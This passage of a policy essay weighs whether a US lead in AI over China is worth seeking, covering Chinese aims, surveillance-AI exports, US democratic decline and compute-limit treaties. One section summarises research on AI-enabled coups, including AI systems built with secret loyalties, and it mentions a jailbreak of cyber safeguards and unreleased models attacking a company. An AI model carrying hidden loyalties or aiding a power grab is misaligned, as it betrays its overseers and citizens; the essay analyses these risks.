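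Amodei comes close to accepting that a foreign lead wouldn't prevent this harm. He writes that AI-enabled totalitarianism "may even be the default outcome within China", and his fear of separate autocratic spheres implies the same. If he is right, the suffering of people in China is a strong reason to fear AI in the CCP's hands but a weaker reason to seek the lead. Suppose this suffering counts for 20 points on the earlier 0-to-100 scale, and has a 90 percent chance of happening if China leads and an 80 percent chance if the United States does. It then adds only 2 points to the case for an American lead. Someone who thinks, like Corr, that an American lead would open China up to democracy can fairly put the second probability much lower, but needs to explain how the lead would have that effect.

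## How a dominant China might treat other countries

If a Western lead would do little for people inside China, the third premise has to depend mostly on what the CCP would do to everybody else. People who use the premise are often vague about this. The critic of chip controls in the Cairo Review complains that American policymakers fear an AI lead would let China "gain unspecified advantages". More specific predictions range from China taking Taiwan but mostly leaving others alone, to a worldwide dictatorship.

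### Four predictions

In the mildest prediction, a dominant CCP would use its power to secure its own rule and settle its territorial claims. *What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) comes closest to this view, arguing that China cares about its borders, sovereignty and foreign trade, and has little interest in running the world. Scobell and He (2026) also find Beijing's intentions "remarkably parochial and inwardly focused", though they think China poses a real challenge to American interests. Both works describe China's current aims, so applying their findings to a China with a decisive advantage in AI is an extrapolation. Even this prediction is mild only by comparison, because China's claims include Taiwan, a democracy of 23 million people, and most of the South China Sea.

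A harsher prediction is that China would surround itself with dependent states. *The long game* (Doshi, 2021) describes what a fully realised Chinese order in Asia might look like: American forces would leave Japan and Korea, American alliances in the region would end, and China's neighbours would defer to it. Rush Doshi later worked on China policy in the Biden White House. Elbridge Colby, an undersecretary of defense under Trump, has written that China could turn to the Philippines or Vietnam after subduing Taiwan. Dependence could also be economic, and Chhabra, speaking for Anthropic, told senators that Beijing wants the rest of the world to need Chinese products while China needs nothing from abroad.

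Other writers expect Beijing to change international rules. In the global half of Doshi's forecast, China leads international institutions, splits Western alliances, spreads autocratic norms and keeps military bases around the world. *China’s Threat to Global Democracy*, a Journal of Democracy article, argues that Beijing wants a world order that privileges its form of government, and that it is already trying to "corrupt and destabilize democracies".

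The worst outcome is the global totalitarian dictatorship that Amodei fears and presents as a possibility. Aschenbrenner describes a similar outcome, in which a dictator rules forever. None of the China specialists named here predicts a global dictatorship. Doshi expects "partial hegemony" over parts of the developing world, which might gradually spread to industrial countries, and Scobell and He reject the idea that Beijing has a detailed plan for world domination. The case for taking a global dictatorship seriously rests mostly on what AI might make possible, rather than on evidence about what the CCP wants.

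The case for seeking a lead depends heavily on which prediction you believe. The earlier table of invented scores gave authoritarian dominance a 10, which fits the harsher predictions. Someone who expected China to take what it claims and then mostly stop might give it a 35. Lead-seeking would then beat the alternative that mostly fails by 4 points instead of 14.

### The dispute over what Beijing wants

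Doshi built a database of more than five million words of Chinese texts, including party documents and the memoirs and daily records of senior officials. He argues that party texts are worth reading closely because they tell officials what to do. He also asks whether China has institutions that could carry out a grand strategy, and whether its conduct fits the texts. He finds three strategies since the Cold War, and thinks each began when Beijing changed its mind about how strong or threatening the United States was:

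- From 1989 to 2008, after the Tiananmen massacre, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse, China quietly weakened American power over it. It bought mines, missiles and submarines to keep the US Navy away, and joined regional bodies partly to stall them.
- From 2008 to 2016, after the financial crisis, it began to build its own order in Asia. It acquired aircraft carriers and landing ships, founded its own banks and put economic pressure on neighbours such as Japan.
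- Since about 2017, after Brexit and Trump's first election, it has pursued the same goals worldwide, with overseas bases and a drive to lead in technologies such as AI.

The slogan of the third period is "great changes unseen in a century", which Xi Jinping has used in dozens of speeches. He pairs it with "national rejuvenation", due by 2049. Doshi takes rejuvenation to mean replacing the United States as the world's leading state.

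China's conduct fits this account fairly well, but the texts support its last step less firmly. In Doshi's *Featured Excerpt from The Long Game* (2021), several of the plainest statements about overtaking America come from academics and commentators. One of them, Zhang Yunling, who has sometimes advised the foreign ministry, expects China to rank first in "comprehensive strength" by 2050. The state news agency Xinhua wrote in 2017 that China would "re-ascend to the top of the world". A country can want to be the strongest without wanting to rule the others. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Global Affairs Expert Webinar* (2025), Doshi also attributes to Xi the phrase that the East is rising and the West is falling. But China Leadership Monitor's *Chinese Views of U.S. Decline* found no open source that directly quotes Xi using it unambiguously, though many Chinese sources link it to the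 "great changes" he talks about.

Kang and colleagues used a computer to analyse 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches. Their sources included the party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, and its magazine, *Qiushi*. They studied three phrases: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". They found little talk of global leadership or hegemony. They also argue that almost every major issue Beijing cares about dates back at least to the nineteenth century, under the Qing dynasty. China's economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023, but in their account its aims didn't grow with it. If they are right, this seriously weakens the claim that more power will make Beijing want more.

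In 2026 *International Security*, the journal that published their article, printed four critical letters with a reply (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026, *Correspondence*). Two China scholars, Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall, object that counting words can miss the euphemisms Beijing uses when it attacks the United States. Another objection in the letters is that even if China's goals haven't changed, it takes more risks to pursue them as its capabilities grow. In the webinar, Doshi described a recent case in which a Chinese water cannon seriously injured a Philippine sailor.

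Both sides could be right about much of this. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter post defending Kang and colleagues, usefully proposes asking whether China's growing power has expanded the limited set of issues on which it is willing to use coercion, or only made it tougher on the same ones. The clashes in the South China Sea are mostly tougher enforcement of old claims. The search for distant bases looks more like an expansion, although any trading country with a large navy would probably want some.

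Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, also reads China's aims as limited, but she relies less on official statements. According to APARC's *A World Safe for Autocracy*, an account of her Stanford talk, she thinks the party mainly wants to survive at home, and tries to do so through nationalism, security and economic development. Beijing is rigid on matters central to its legitimacy, such as Taiwan, but more flexible on others, and has compromised on some borders when that made the country more secure. She grants that China's success makes autocracy more attractive, but argues that its strategy "doesn't hinge on defeating democracy around the world".

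In a New York Times essay, *Even China Isn't Convinced it Can Replace the U.S*, Weiss acknowledges that China has fed American fears with its military build-up, territorial disputes and partnership with Russia. But she thinks China has limited its support for Russia's war in Ukraine because it fears secondary sanctions, which are penalties on those who do business with Russia. *Pottinger and Gallagher Reply* takes a much darker view of partnerships like the one with Russia, and accuses the CCP of underwriting proxy wars in several regions.

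All these writers could accept that the party feels insecure, but they disagree about how this affects its behavior. Scobell and He think the party fears that Washington wants to break up China and end party rule, and that this fear keeps it focused on national unity and survival. *China's Threat to Global Democracy* argues instead that a party threatened by a liberal world will try to change that world.

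Events in 2021 give some support to the second view. After the United States and Europe imposed sanctions over Xinjiang, China sanctioned members of the European Parliament, and a large investment agreement with the EU collapsed. Beijing may have misjudged the consequences, but it was evidently prepared to risk a lot to punish foreign critics of its conduct at home. So even a purely defensive party could want some control over what foreigners say about it. If it had a decisive advantage, foreigners might fare worse than even the mildest prediction seems to imply.

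### Who buys Chinese surveillance AI

China already helps other governments watch their citizens. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected data on the worldwide trade in surveillance AI and found that China exports substantially more of it than any other country. China's advantage is also larger in this field than in other frontier technologies. Part of the reason is probably that police contracts help Chinese companies start exporting.

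The buyers of China's surveillance AI are disproportionately autocracies and weak democracies. Beraja and colleagues found no such pattern in other frontier technologies that China sells, or in AI that the United States sells. This suggests that these governments aren't just buying more of everything from China because it is cheap or because they are on good terms with Beijing. They are especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years when they have unrest at home, much as Chinese officials buy more of it after local protests.

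These purchases also coincide with a wider decline in the buyers' political institutions. That doesn't show that the technology caused the decline, because a government becoming more repressive may weaken the courts and buy cameras at the same time. Beraja and colleagues conclude only that China "may be" exporting its surveillance state.

The study is good evidence that Beijing will sell tools of repression to governments that want them, but not that China would force autocracy on countries that don't want it. According to Democracy Digest, Paul Scharre, who has written a book on AI and power, thinks China "is not foisting their model on an unwilling world". Doshi thinks the exports and China's training of foreign police have still put pressure on democracy, and names Myanmar and Botswana as places they have affected. A dominant China might give better tools to the governments that want them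 and protect those governments from foreign pressure. But China already makes these sales while its best models are behind American ones, so an American lead wouldn't necessarily stop them.

### What Beijing proposes for AI

China's public proposals for AI emphasise equality and cooperation between countries rather than Chinese dominance. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. It calls for a larger voice for developing countries and supports talks at the United Nations on an international body to govern AI. It opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs and forming exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly with its headquarters in Shanghai.

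Nearly all of this would help a country that is behind. American chip controls are an obvious example of what the initiative opposes, and the United Nations would give Beijing more say than Amodei's coalition of democracies would. If China were far ahead, the same principles would mainly restrict China, and we can't tell from its present support whether it would keep to them. The emphasis on sovereignty fits the limited reading, but it also suits the CCP because it leaves governments largely free to decide how to use AI on their own people.

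This is part of a larger disagreement over how much to believe official statements. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in another of the four letters, objects that Kang and colleagues measured "what China says it wants" instead of what it wants. A reader commenting on Pekingnology's post makes the same point from history, saying that Imperial Japan talked about shared prosperity before it built an empire, and that other great powers talked about protecting trade or reuniting their people.

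A government's denial that it wants hegemony is weak evidence that it doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 percent of governments that wanted hegemony would deny it, and so would 99 percent of those that didn't. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that China wanted hegemony should lower that estimate only to 49 percent after hearing China deny it.

Pekingnology argues that Beijing teaches its peaceful message in schools and to 100 million party members, so contradicting it later would be politically damaging. This argument has some merit, but Chinese citizens learn about more than peace. Weiss reports surveys in which majorities support military spending, and in her own survey experiments, people disapproved when the government wasn't tough enough. Public opinion might therefore push a stronger China towards confrontation. A government with powerful AI could also find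 it easier to change the message it teaches.

Hawkish statements deserve the same suspicion, as Doshi himself says that Chinese leaders have a political incentive to claim they are winning. Officials also sometimes present China as an example to the world, which is hard to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' claim that it doesn't export ideology. *A world unsafe for democracy?*, in the Journal of the British Academy, quotes Xi's claim in 2021 that China had "created a new model for human advancement". In 2017 a vice foreign minister praised a human rights forum in Beijing for "translating domestic governance philosophies into international consensus". These statements might be boasts, but Doshi also points to China's conduct. He says that when Chinese officials ran about a third of the UN's specialised agencies, Beijing often used this to promote its political preferences and steer contracts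 to China. That is a modest form of rule-writing, and other powerful countries do similar things.

### Conduct without limits

A bigger difficulty is that everything we know about how China behaves comes from a period when other countries could resist it. A decisive advantage in AI would remove most of that resistance. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Will China Dominate the Future?* observes that nobody can fully predict how AI will change what the two powers can do. We know even less about what either would then choose to do.

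Suppose a government subdues a neighbour whenever it values the result more than the losses it would take, and that those losses would be 50 today. One government values the result at 5 and another at 30. Both leave the neighbour alone, so their records look identical. If AI cuts the losses to 10, only the second government attacks. We could learn from their past restraint only that neither valued the result at more than 50.

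Much of the evidence that China has limited aims comes from a time when other countries could constrain it. Deng Xiaoping's advice to hide China's capabilities and bide its time suggests that its early restraint owed a lot to weakness. China's continued restraint as its economy grew fourteenfold is stronger evidence, but even in 2023 the United States spent $810 billion on defence, compared with nearly $300 billion for China. And if fear of sanctions limits China's help to Russia, that limit would disappear once China was strong enough to ignore them. Weiss's account makes coexistence today more plausible, but it is little evidence of how China would act if it no longer needed to coexist.

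The same reasoning weakens the evidence that China has expansive aims. Some of its coercion may come from fear of the United States. If it no longer faced a threat, it might behave better, or it might try to make sure that none could return.

Weiss stresses that Chinese policy results from arguments among local governments, industries and party factions, who often carry out Beijing's orders badly. If AI let the leadership do without these groups, policy would depend more on the wishes of a few leaders, or just one. Even if we knew exactly what the party wants today, we wouldn't know what Xi's successor would want with that much power.

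This applies to any holder of a decisive advantage, including the United States, whose conduct abroad has also had limits. When evidence is this weak, people tend to fall back on what they already believed. Mitter (2021) remarks in *The World China Wants* that answers about China's ambitions often reveal more about modern biases than about what a Chinese superpower would do.

China's behavior where it already faces few limits is some evidence of how it would treat other countries if it were dominant. The Chinese Communist Party faces few limits inside China's borders, and its treatment of the Uyghurs shows how far it will go against people it regards as a threat. But most foreigners don't threaten its rule or its territory, so its treatment of the Uyghurs is a better guide to how it would treat Taiwan than to how it would treat Brazil.

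Rare-earth magnets are a more encouraging case. China dominates their production, and American industry can't run for long without them. By May 2025 Beijing had restricted exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, but according to The Cairo Review it did so in retaliation for American controls. A government bent on domination might have started earlier and demanded more. However, the United States could hit back, so China's power was limited in this case too.

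It is too early to draw a firm conclusion from this evidence, but a dominant China would arguably be more likely to make other countries dependent on it than to rule them directly.

 

If the CCP could already make other governments obey on the matters it cared about, it would gain little by governing billions of unwilling foreigners itself. A worldwide dictatorship remains possible mainly because AI might make direct rule easy, and because a single ruler might want it for reasons that today's party doesn't have.

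### Observations that would help

Some future events would fit one prediction much better than another.

| What to look at | Would favour limited aims | Would favour wider aims |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial claims | The list stays about the same as China grows stronger | Beijing claims places it has never claimed before |
| Economic pressure | Beijing uses it over Taiwan or Xinjiang, or to retaliate | Beijing uses it to choose other countries' leaders, laws or allies |
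| Surveillance AI | Chinese companies sell to anyone who pays | Beijing subsidises friendly autocrats and keeps remote access to their systems |
| Small countries that already depend on China | They change governments and policies freely | Their governments need Beijing's approval |
| Party documents not meant for foreigners | They match the public denials | They discuss how to govern or remake other countries |
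| Technologies in which China leads | It accepts rules that restrict its own conduct | It drops the principles it supported when it was behind |

China's current treatment of small countries is probably the best evidence of how it would treat others if it were dominant, because small countries have the least power to resist and so are closest to the position every country would be in. Internal Communist Party documents would also be valuable, but outsiders rarely see them.

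An invasion of Taiwan would do little to show which of the four predictions is right, because it fits all of them. It would show that Beijing was willing to fight a terrible war for something it has claimed since 1949. Beijing's next actions would be better evidence, especially whether it began to make new demands on the Philippines or Vietnam.

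## Whether a democratic leader would use dominance better

The fourth premise is that a democratic leader would use its power better than an authoritarian one. Supporters usually argue that a democratic government answers to its own people. This doesn't show whether it would still answer to them if it had very powerful AI, or how much that accountability would help people in other countries.

### What restrains an elected government

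Voters can remove a democratic leader, lawmakers can refuse to fund the leader's plans, judges can block orders, and reporters can expose abuses. Officials and soldiers can refuse an order in any country, but in a democracy they are less likely to be imprisoned for it. AI could weaken each of these checks, and most of them do little to protect foreigners even now.

| Check | How AI could weaken it | What it does for foreigners |
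|---|---|---|
| Elections | Leaders could use personalised propaganda to shape voters' opinions | They have no vote, so they depend on how much the voters care about them |
| Lawmakers | The executive could act faster than they can investigate | Lawmakers answer to voters at home |
| Courts | Harmful new uses may be legal because nobody foresaw them | Judges usually protect people abroad much less than citizens |
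| A free press | Surveillance could expose reporters' sources | Reporters can publicise abuses, but voters have to act on the news |
| Officials who refuse | AI could do their work | Some refuse to harm foreigners too |

Officials and soldiers who refuse to take part in abuses can protect foreigners directly. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US soldiers and a group of villagers, and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked the villagers. He saved some of the villagers, though US soldiers killed hundreds of others that day.

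Refusal is also the check that AI could remove most completely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an illegal order has to pass through 200 people, each with a 2 percent chance of refusing and telling a reporter. If they decide independently, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one will do so. If AI does most of the work and only five people need to know, the chance falls to about 10 percent.

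### How democracies have treated foreigners

Britain and France held competitive elections while they ruled hundreds of millions of people overseas, most of whom couldn't vote in those elections. So democracy at home doesn't guarantee decent treatment of people abroad.

A better precedent for a defender to cite is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. It didn't try to conquer the Soviet Union, and it spent billions of dollars on rebuilding Western Europe, including western Germany, its recent enemy. Stalin probably wouldn't have done the same with a monopoly on the bomb. But the early American arsenal was small and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe, so the monopoly wasn't a decisive advantage. Washington also wanted strong allies against Moscow. In 1953 and 1954 it helped to overthrow the governments of Iran and Guatemala, which were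 too weak to retaliate. This record suggests that the United States treats countries better when it needs them, and it would need them less if it were dominant.

Voters sometimes object to what their government does abroad. In the midterm elections of November 2026, many Americans were angry about the war with Iran, according to Prothom Alo's *Democrats take US Congress in sweeping midterm repudiation of Trump*. The Democrats, who won, blamed the war for driving up prices. Elections are a real check on the government, and people in China have nothing like it, but this check depends partly on the war affecting voters themselves. A war fought with drones, with few American deaths and little effect on prices, might bother them much less.

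### Where Amodei draws the line

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei ranks the actors he fears by their access to AI, their existing political power, and their history of repression. He lists the CCP first, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then other undemocratic countries with large data centres. Those countries could seize the computers and run powerful models but couldn't develop better ones. He puts AI companies last, and finds this awkward to discuss because he heads one.

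He worries that a democratic government that needs fewer people could get around the safeguards that normally stop the army and the intelligence agencies from turning on citizens. He adds that some democracies, which he doesn't name, are already letting these safeguards erode. The ranking doesn't specify the gap between first and second place, so someone could accept it and still think that democracies come a very close second, which would leave only a weak case for seeking the lead.

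Amodei says democracies should use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. But he thinks the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution. In the past nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil liberties laws, and maybe a constitutional amendment, to prevent this.

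He finds it harder to draw a line for fully autonomous weapons and for AI that advises on strategy, because democracies have legitimate uses for both. He asks for great caution and for oversight that might involve branches of government other than the executive.

These limits would mostly protect a democracy's own citizens. A government could respect the ban on domestic surveillance and still watch everybody in a foreign country. Amodei's proposed international taboo would protect foreigners too, but nobody could enforce it against a country with a decisive advantage.

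### How a few people could take over a democracy

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy. They think the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the top AI projects. According to *AI-enabled coups*, AI that surpassed the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking could free plotters from needing other people's obedience. Davidson and colleagues see three main dangers:

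- The head of an institution could make its AI workforce loyal to one person, so that replacing human staff would also remove everyone who might refuse.
- Somebody could build secret loyalties into AI systems during development. An army might then buy and rely on systems that would obey an outsider at the decisive moment.
- A few senior people in a company or the government could keep the most capable AI to themselves, and use it to increase their power until they could stage a coup.

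A takeover could also be gradual. Wiblin's (2025) interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* covers military coups, private groups that build their own AI-controlled forces, and elected leaders who use AI to dismantle checks and balances. An elected leader would start with legal authority and control of the army, and each step toward a takeover might look like an ordinary political dispute.

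Some of the remedies could make it harder to keep a lead over China. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and more government oversight of AI projects. They also want developers to share their best systems with several institutions, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. But each additional person with access gives China another person to steal from. A government that wanted to protect its lead might merge the top projects, limit access to a small group and keep the work secret. That would make theft harder, but it would also make a coup easier. A lead over China doesn't require concentrating control in this way, because several American companies could stay ahead together.

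All of this is a forecast about AI that would outperform the best experts in several fields, and nobody can estimate the probability of a coup with much confidence. The same dangers exist in China, where someone plotting a coup would face fewer independent institutions. The possibility of a coup therefore narrows the gap between the two outcomes in Amodei's ranking without reversing their order, since anyone who took over a dominant democracy would also gain its power over other countries.

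### The United States as the likely leader

In practice, the CCP should be compared with the United States rather than with an ideal democracy. V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, combines the judgements of thousands of experts into scores for each country. Its liberal democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and covers elections, civil liberties and checks on the executive. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the United States a score of 0.79 for 2023 and 0.57 for 2025. The country fell from 20th to 51st place out of 179 in one year, and for the first time in more than 50 years V-Dem does not count it as a liberal democracy. A fall of this size took more than four years in Viktor Orbán's Hungary and about a decade in Turkey and India.

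The biggest drop was in the power of Congress to restrain the president, from 0.86 to 0.61, the lowest level in over a century. In 2025 Trump signed 225 executive orders, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. He also fired independent inspectors at 17 or more agencies. The score for freedom of expression fell from 0.94 to 0.73 between 2023 and 2025. The score for the courts fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84. The decline in Congress's power is especially worrying for foreigners, because lawmakers control the money for wars and can investigate how a president conducts them.

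Freedom House, an American group that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties, found a much smaller decline. Its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives the United States 81 out of 100, down from 84 the year before, and still rates it free. It also reports that only one other free country fell as far that year. L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026) reports that the US score is the country's lowest since the 100-point scale began in 2002 and the same as South Africa's.

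Both organisations report a decline but disagree about its size. V-Dem's scores depend on expert opinion, and most of its election measures for 2025 carry over from the 2024 vote. In a commentary printed with the report, four of the project's five principal investigators note that there are many ways to parse the data. Even on V-Dem's harsher account, the United States is still a democracy, while China is among the lowest-scoring countries in the world. But these scores measure how governments treat their own people, and only indirectly how they would treat everyone else.

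A dispute in early 2026 tested whether a company could hold the US government to limits like Amodei's. The defence department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to sabotage. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related measure.

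The department made a reasonable argument that elected officials, not a private company, should decide how the army uses its tools. But lawful use is a weak limit if Amodei is right that the law hasn't caught up with AI surveillance. The dispute also shows that buying from several suppliers stops one company from controlling the government's AI, but lets the government replace a company that refuses with one that agrees.

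### Whether a promise to share would bind

Under a lead-then-share strategy, other countries accept the leader's terms in return for benefits that mostly come later. Until the leader has won, it has good reasons to keep its word, because it needs Dutch chipmaking machines, Taiwanese chips and allies who won't sell either to China. Once it no longer needs them, those reasons disappear. Economists call such a promise time-inconsistent.

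Atoms for Peace, Amodei's model for sharing, gives an example. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur nuclear power station for 30 years. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress tightened the conditions for nuclear exports, even under existing agreements, and the United States eventually stopped supplying the fuel. It had a serious reason, and it helped arrange for France to take over the supply. If the United States had a decisive advantage in AI, a country in India's position might have no other supplier.

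A change of government can also end a promise. Nord and colleagues describe how the Trump administration dismantled USAID, the main American foreign aid agency, and ended more than 90 percent of its contracts in early 2025. Many people in poor countries depended on that aid and had no way to make the US government continue it.

Countries might join the coalition even if they had little faith in it. Suppose a country would gain 20 points if the leader kept its promise to share the benefits, but would lose 8 points either way by living under the leader's terms. If staying outside did it no harm, the country would join only if it saw more than a 40 percent chance that the leader would keep the promise. If staying outside meant losing 6 points, it would join at any chance above 10 percent. A long list of members would then be weak evidence that any of them believed the promise.

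In June 2026 the US government showed that it could quickly cut foreign customers off from American AI. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an order on 12 June to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier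 model.

Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. The company had seen a demonstration that found only a few minor, already known flaws, and it said other public models could find them too. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the danger, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. But a restriction based on nationality was an odd response, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak.

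The order applied to citizens of allied countries as well as Chinese citizens. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, responded by raising the issue of technological sovereignty and pointing to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips, according to the Estonian news report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (am.ee, 2026). That is a natural reaction from a country that would be among the first to join Amodei's coalition.

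The order is better evidence of how little protection foreign users have than of a leader breaking its word, since Washington hadn't promised anybody access to these models and wasn't using the order to extract concessions. One department cut foreign users off within a day, with a letter that didn't specify its concern. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but it objected that this order didn't follow a fair and transparent process set out in law. A promise to share would be worth more if members had a right to such a process, and more still if they had a vote in it.

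The leader could make its promise more believable by giving up some control before it wins. It could let members hold copies of its models, or build large data centres on their territory and under their control. Members could then keep some of the benefits even if Washington changed its mind. But each of these steps would also make the leader less dominant and give China another place to steal from. If the leader keeps full control until it has won, however, members will have no security beyond its promise.

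### When a flawed democracy can correct itself

Defenders can accept much of this and answer that democracies can at least correct their mistakes. The midterms strongly support them. The Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). A few months earlier, Nord and colleagues had warned that the administration was trying to gain control over elections, partly by suing 24 states that wouldn't hand over voter records. But the vote went ahead, the president's party lost and he accepted the result. Prothom Alo reports that the Democrats plan to investigate the administration and will be able to block its nominees. Chinese citizens have no comparable way to restrain Xi.

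The wider record is also encouraging. Nord and colleagues report that countries have reversed roughly 70 percent of the declines in democracy in the current worldwide wave. Most reversals came around the end of the first electoral cycle, which is where the United States is now. But some recoveries don't last. Zambia restored its democracy after an election in 2021, but V-Dem counted it as an autocracy again by 2025. In the United States, winning Congress is only a start, since the president still runs the executive branch and can veto bills. After the vote, he ordered a Justice Department probe into impeachment threats, according to CBS News' *2026 midterm election live updates as Trump orders DOJ probe* (2026).

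A democracy can correct itself only if voters can act in time. Trump took office in January 2025, and the Congress that voters elected to restrain him doesn't sit until January 2027. Those two years are as long as the largest lead Anthropic hopes for. If powerful AI arrived at the start of such a period, a president could use it to do things the next Congress couldn't undo, such as replace the officials who might have refused an illegal order.

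Democratic accountability also works badly when the victims can't vote. Americans who were content with their own lives might leave a harsh policy towards foreigners in place for decades. Foreigners can usually wait for a better government or look for other partners, but a country with a decisive advantage could cut them off from other partners.

The longer dominance lasts, the more it matters whether the leader stays democratic. In the earlier table of invented odds, suppose a world nobody dominates scores 30, as Amodei might prefer. Democratic dominance must then score above about 37 for lead-seeking to beat the alternative that mostly works. Suppose also that democratic dominance scores 60 if the leader stays democratic, but only 10, the same as authoritarian dominance, if the leader permanently becomes an autocracy. The average is then above 37 only if the leader has more than a 54 percent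 chance of staying democratic.

A country with a 1 percent chance each year of permanently losing its democracy has a 61 percent chance of keeping it for 50 years. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the chance of keeping it falls to 36 percent. Over a two-year lead, a 2 percent annual risk adds up to only about 4 percent, so anyone who wants an "eternal 1991" needs far more confidence in American institutions than someone who wants a temporary lead.

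## How joint restraint between the United States and China would work

Joint restraint would be an agreement among rivals, above all the United States and China, to slow, cap or halt the most dangerous AI development together. People who trust neither country with a decisive advantage have reason to want one. Defenders of lead-seeking often call such an agreement unworkable, which is hard to judge without looking at what it would contain.

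The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everybody. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a worldwide halt, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented the paper in 2026 at IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI. Other proposals involve only pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development without stopping it.

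### What the two governments would limit

An agreement could limit how much computing power goes into training a model, how far AI takes over AI research, or which finished models companies release.

| Limit on | What inspectors could check | How a country might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Where the chips are and what they are running | Hide chips, or find methods that need fewer of them |
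| Automated AI research | How much compute a company's AI research agents use | Pass research off as ordinary product work |
| Deployment | What customers can buy or download | Keep the model private and use it in secret |

The MIRI draft relies mainly on limits to training compute, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It would ban any run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Developers passed the upper limit some time ago. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times that many operations, and an open model from OpenAI took about five times that many. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows at what size a model becomes dangerous. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving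 cars.

In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed laws that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. This process worries him most. He believes that progress has been drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. But self-improvement is much harder to measure than the size of a training run, because the same AI coders may work on both a company's products and its next model.

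The companies haven't settled what counts as pacing either. In the Carnegie Endowment interview *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), Leicht and Singer ask whether the standard should be what models can do, how companies allocate computing power, or how they divide resources between serving customers and building new systems. According to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model requires extra caution, but they have no common benchmark.

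Limits on deployment would be the easiest to introduce because both governments are already moving that way. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, reports that Washington uses export controls to decide who may use the strongest American models, and that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and restricting them to approved users. But such limits don't cover models that a company runs only internally, so they wouldn't have stopped the unreleased OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

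### Counting the chips

To enforce a limit on training, the two governments would have to know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues want police and intelligence agencies to find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because so few companies make them. Their proposal would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover a well-equipped university laboratory but not home computers.

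A rough calculation shows why the number is so small. If each H100 does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years. A secret site with 10,000 would pass the upper threshold in 28 hours. Inspectors couldn't count on catching an illegal run in progress, so they would have to find the site before the run started.

Electricity use would help reveal some hidden data centres. With cooling, 10,000 H100s draw something like 14 megawatts, which would stand out in an office block but not in an aluminium smelter. A government could probably hide a site of that size, at least for a while, but it would have much more trouble hiding the far bigger sites that companies now use to train their best models. The draft is therefore better at stopping a secret attempt to match the frontier than at stopping every breach of its limit.

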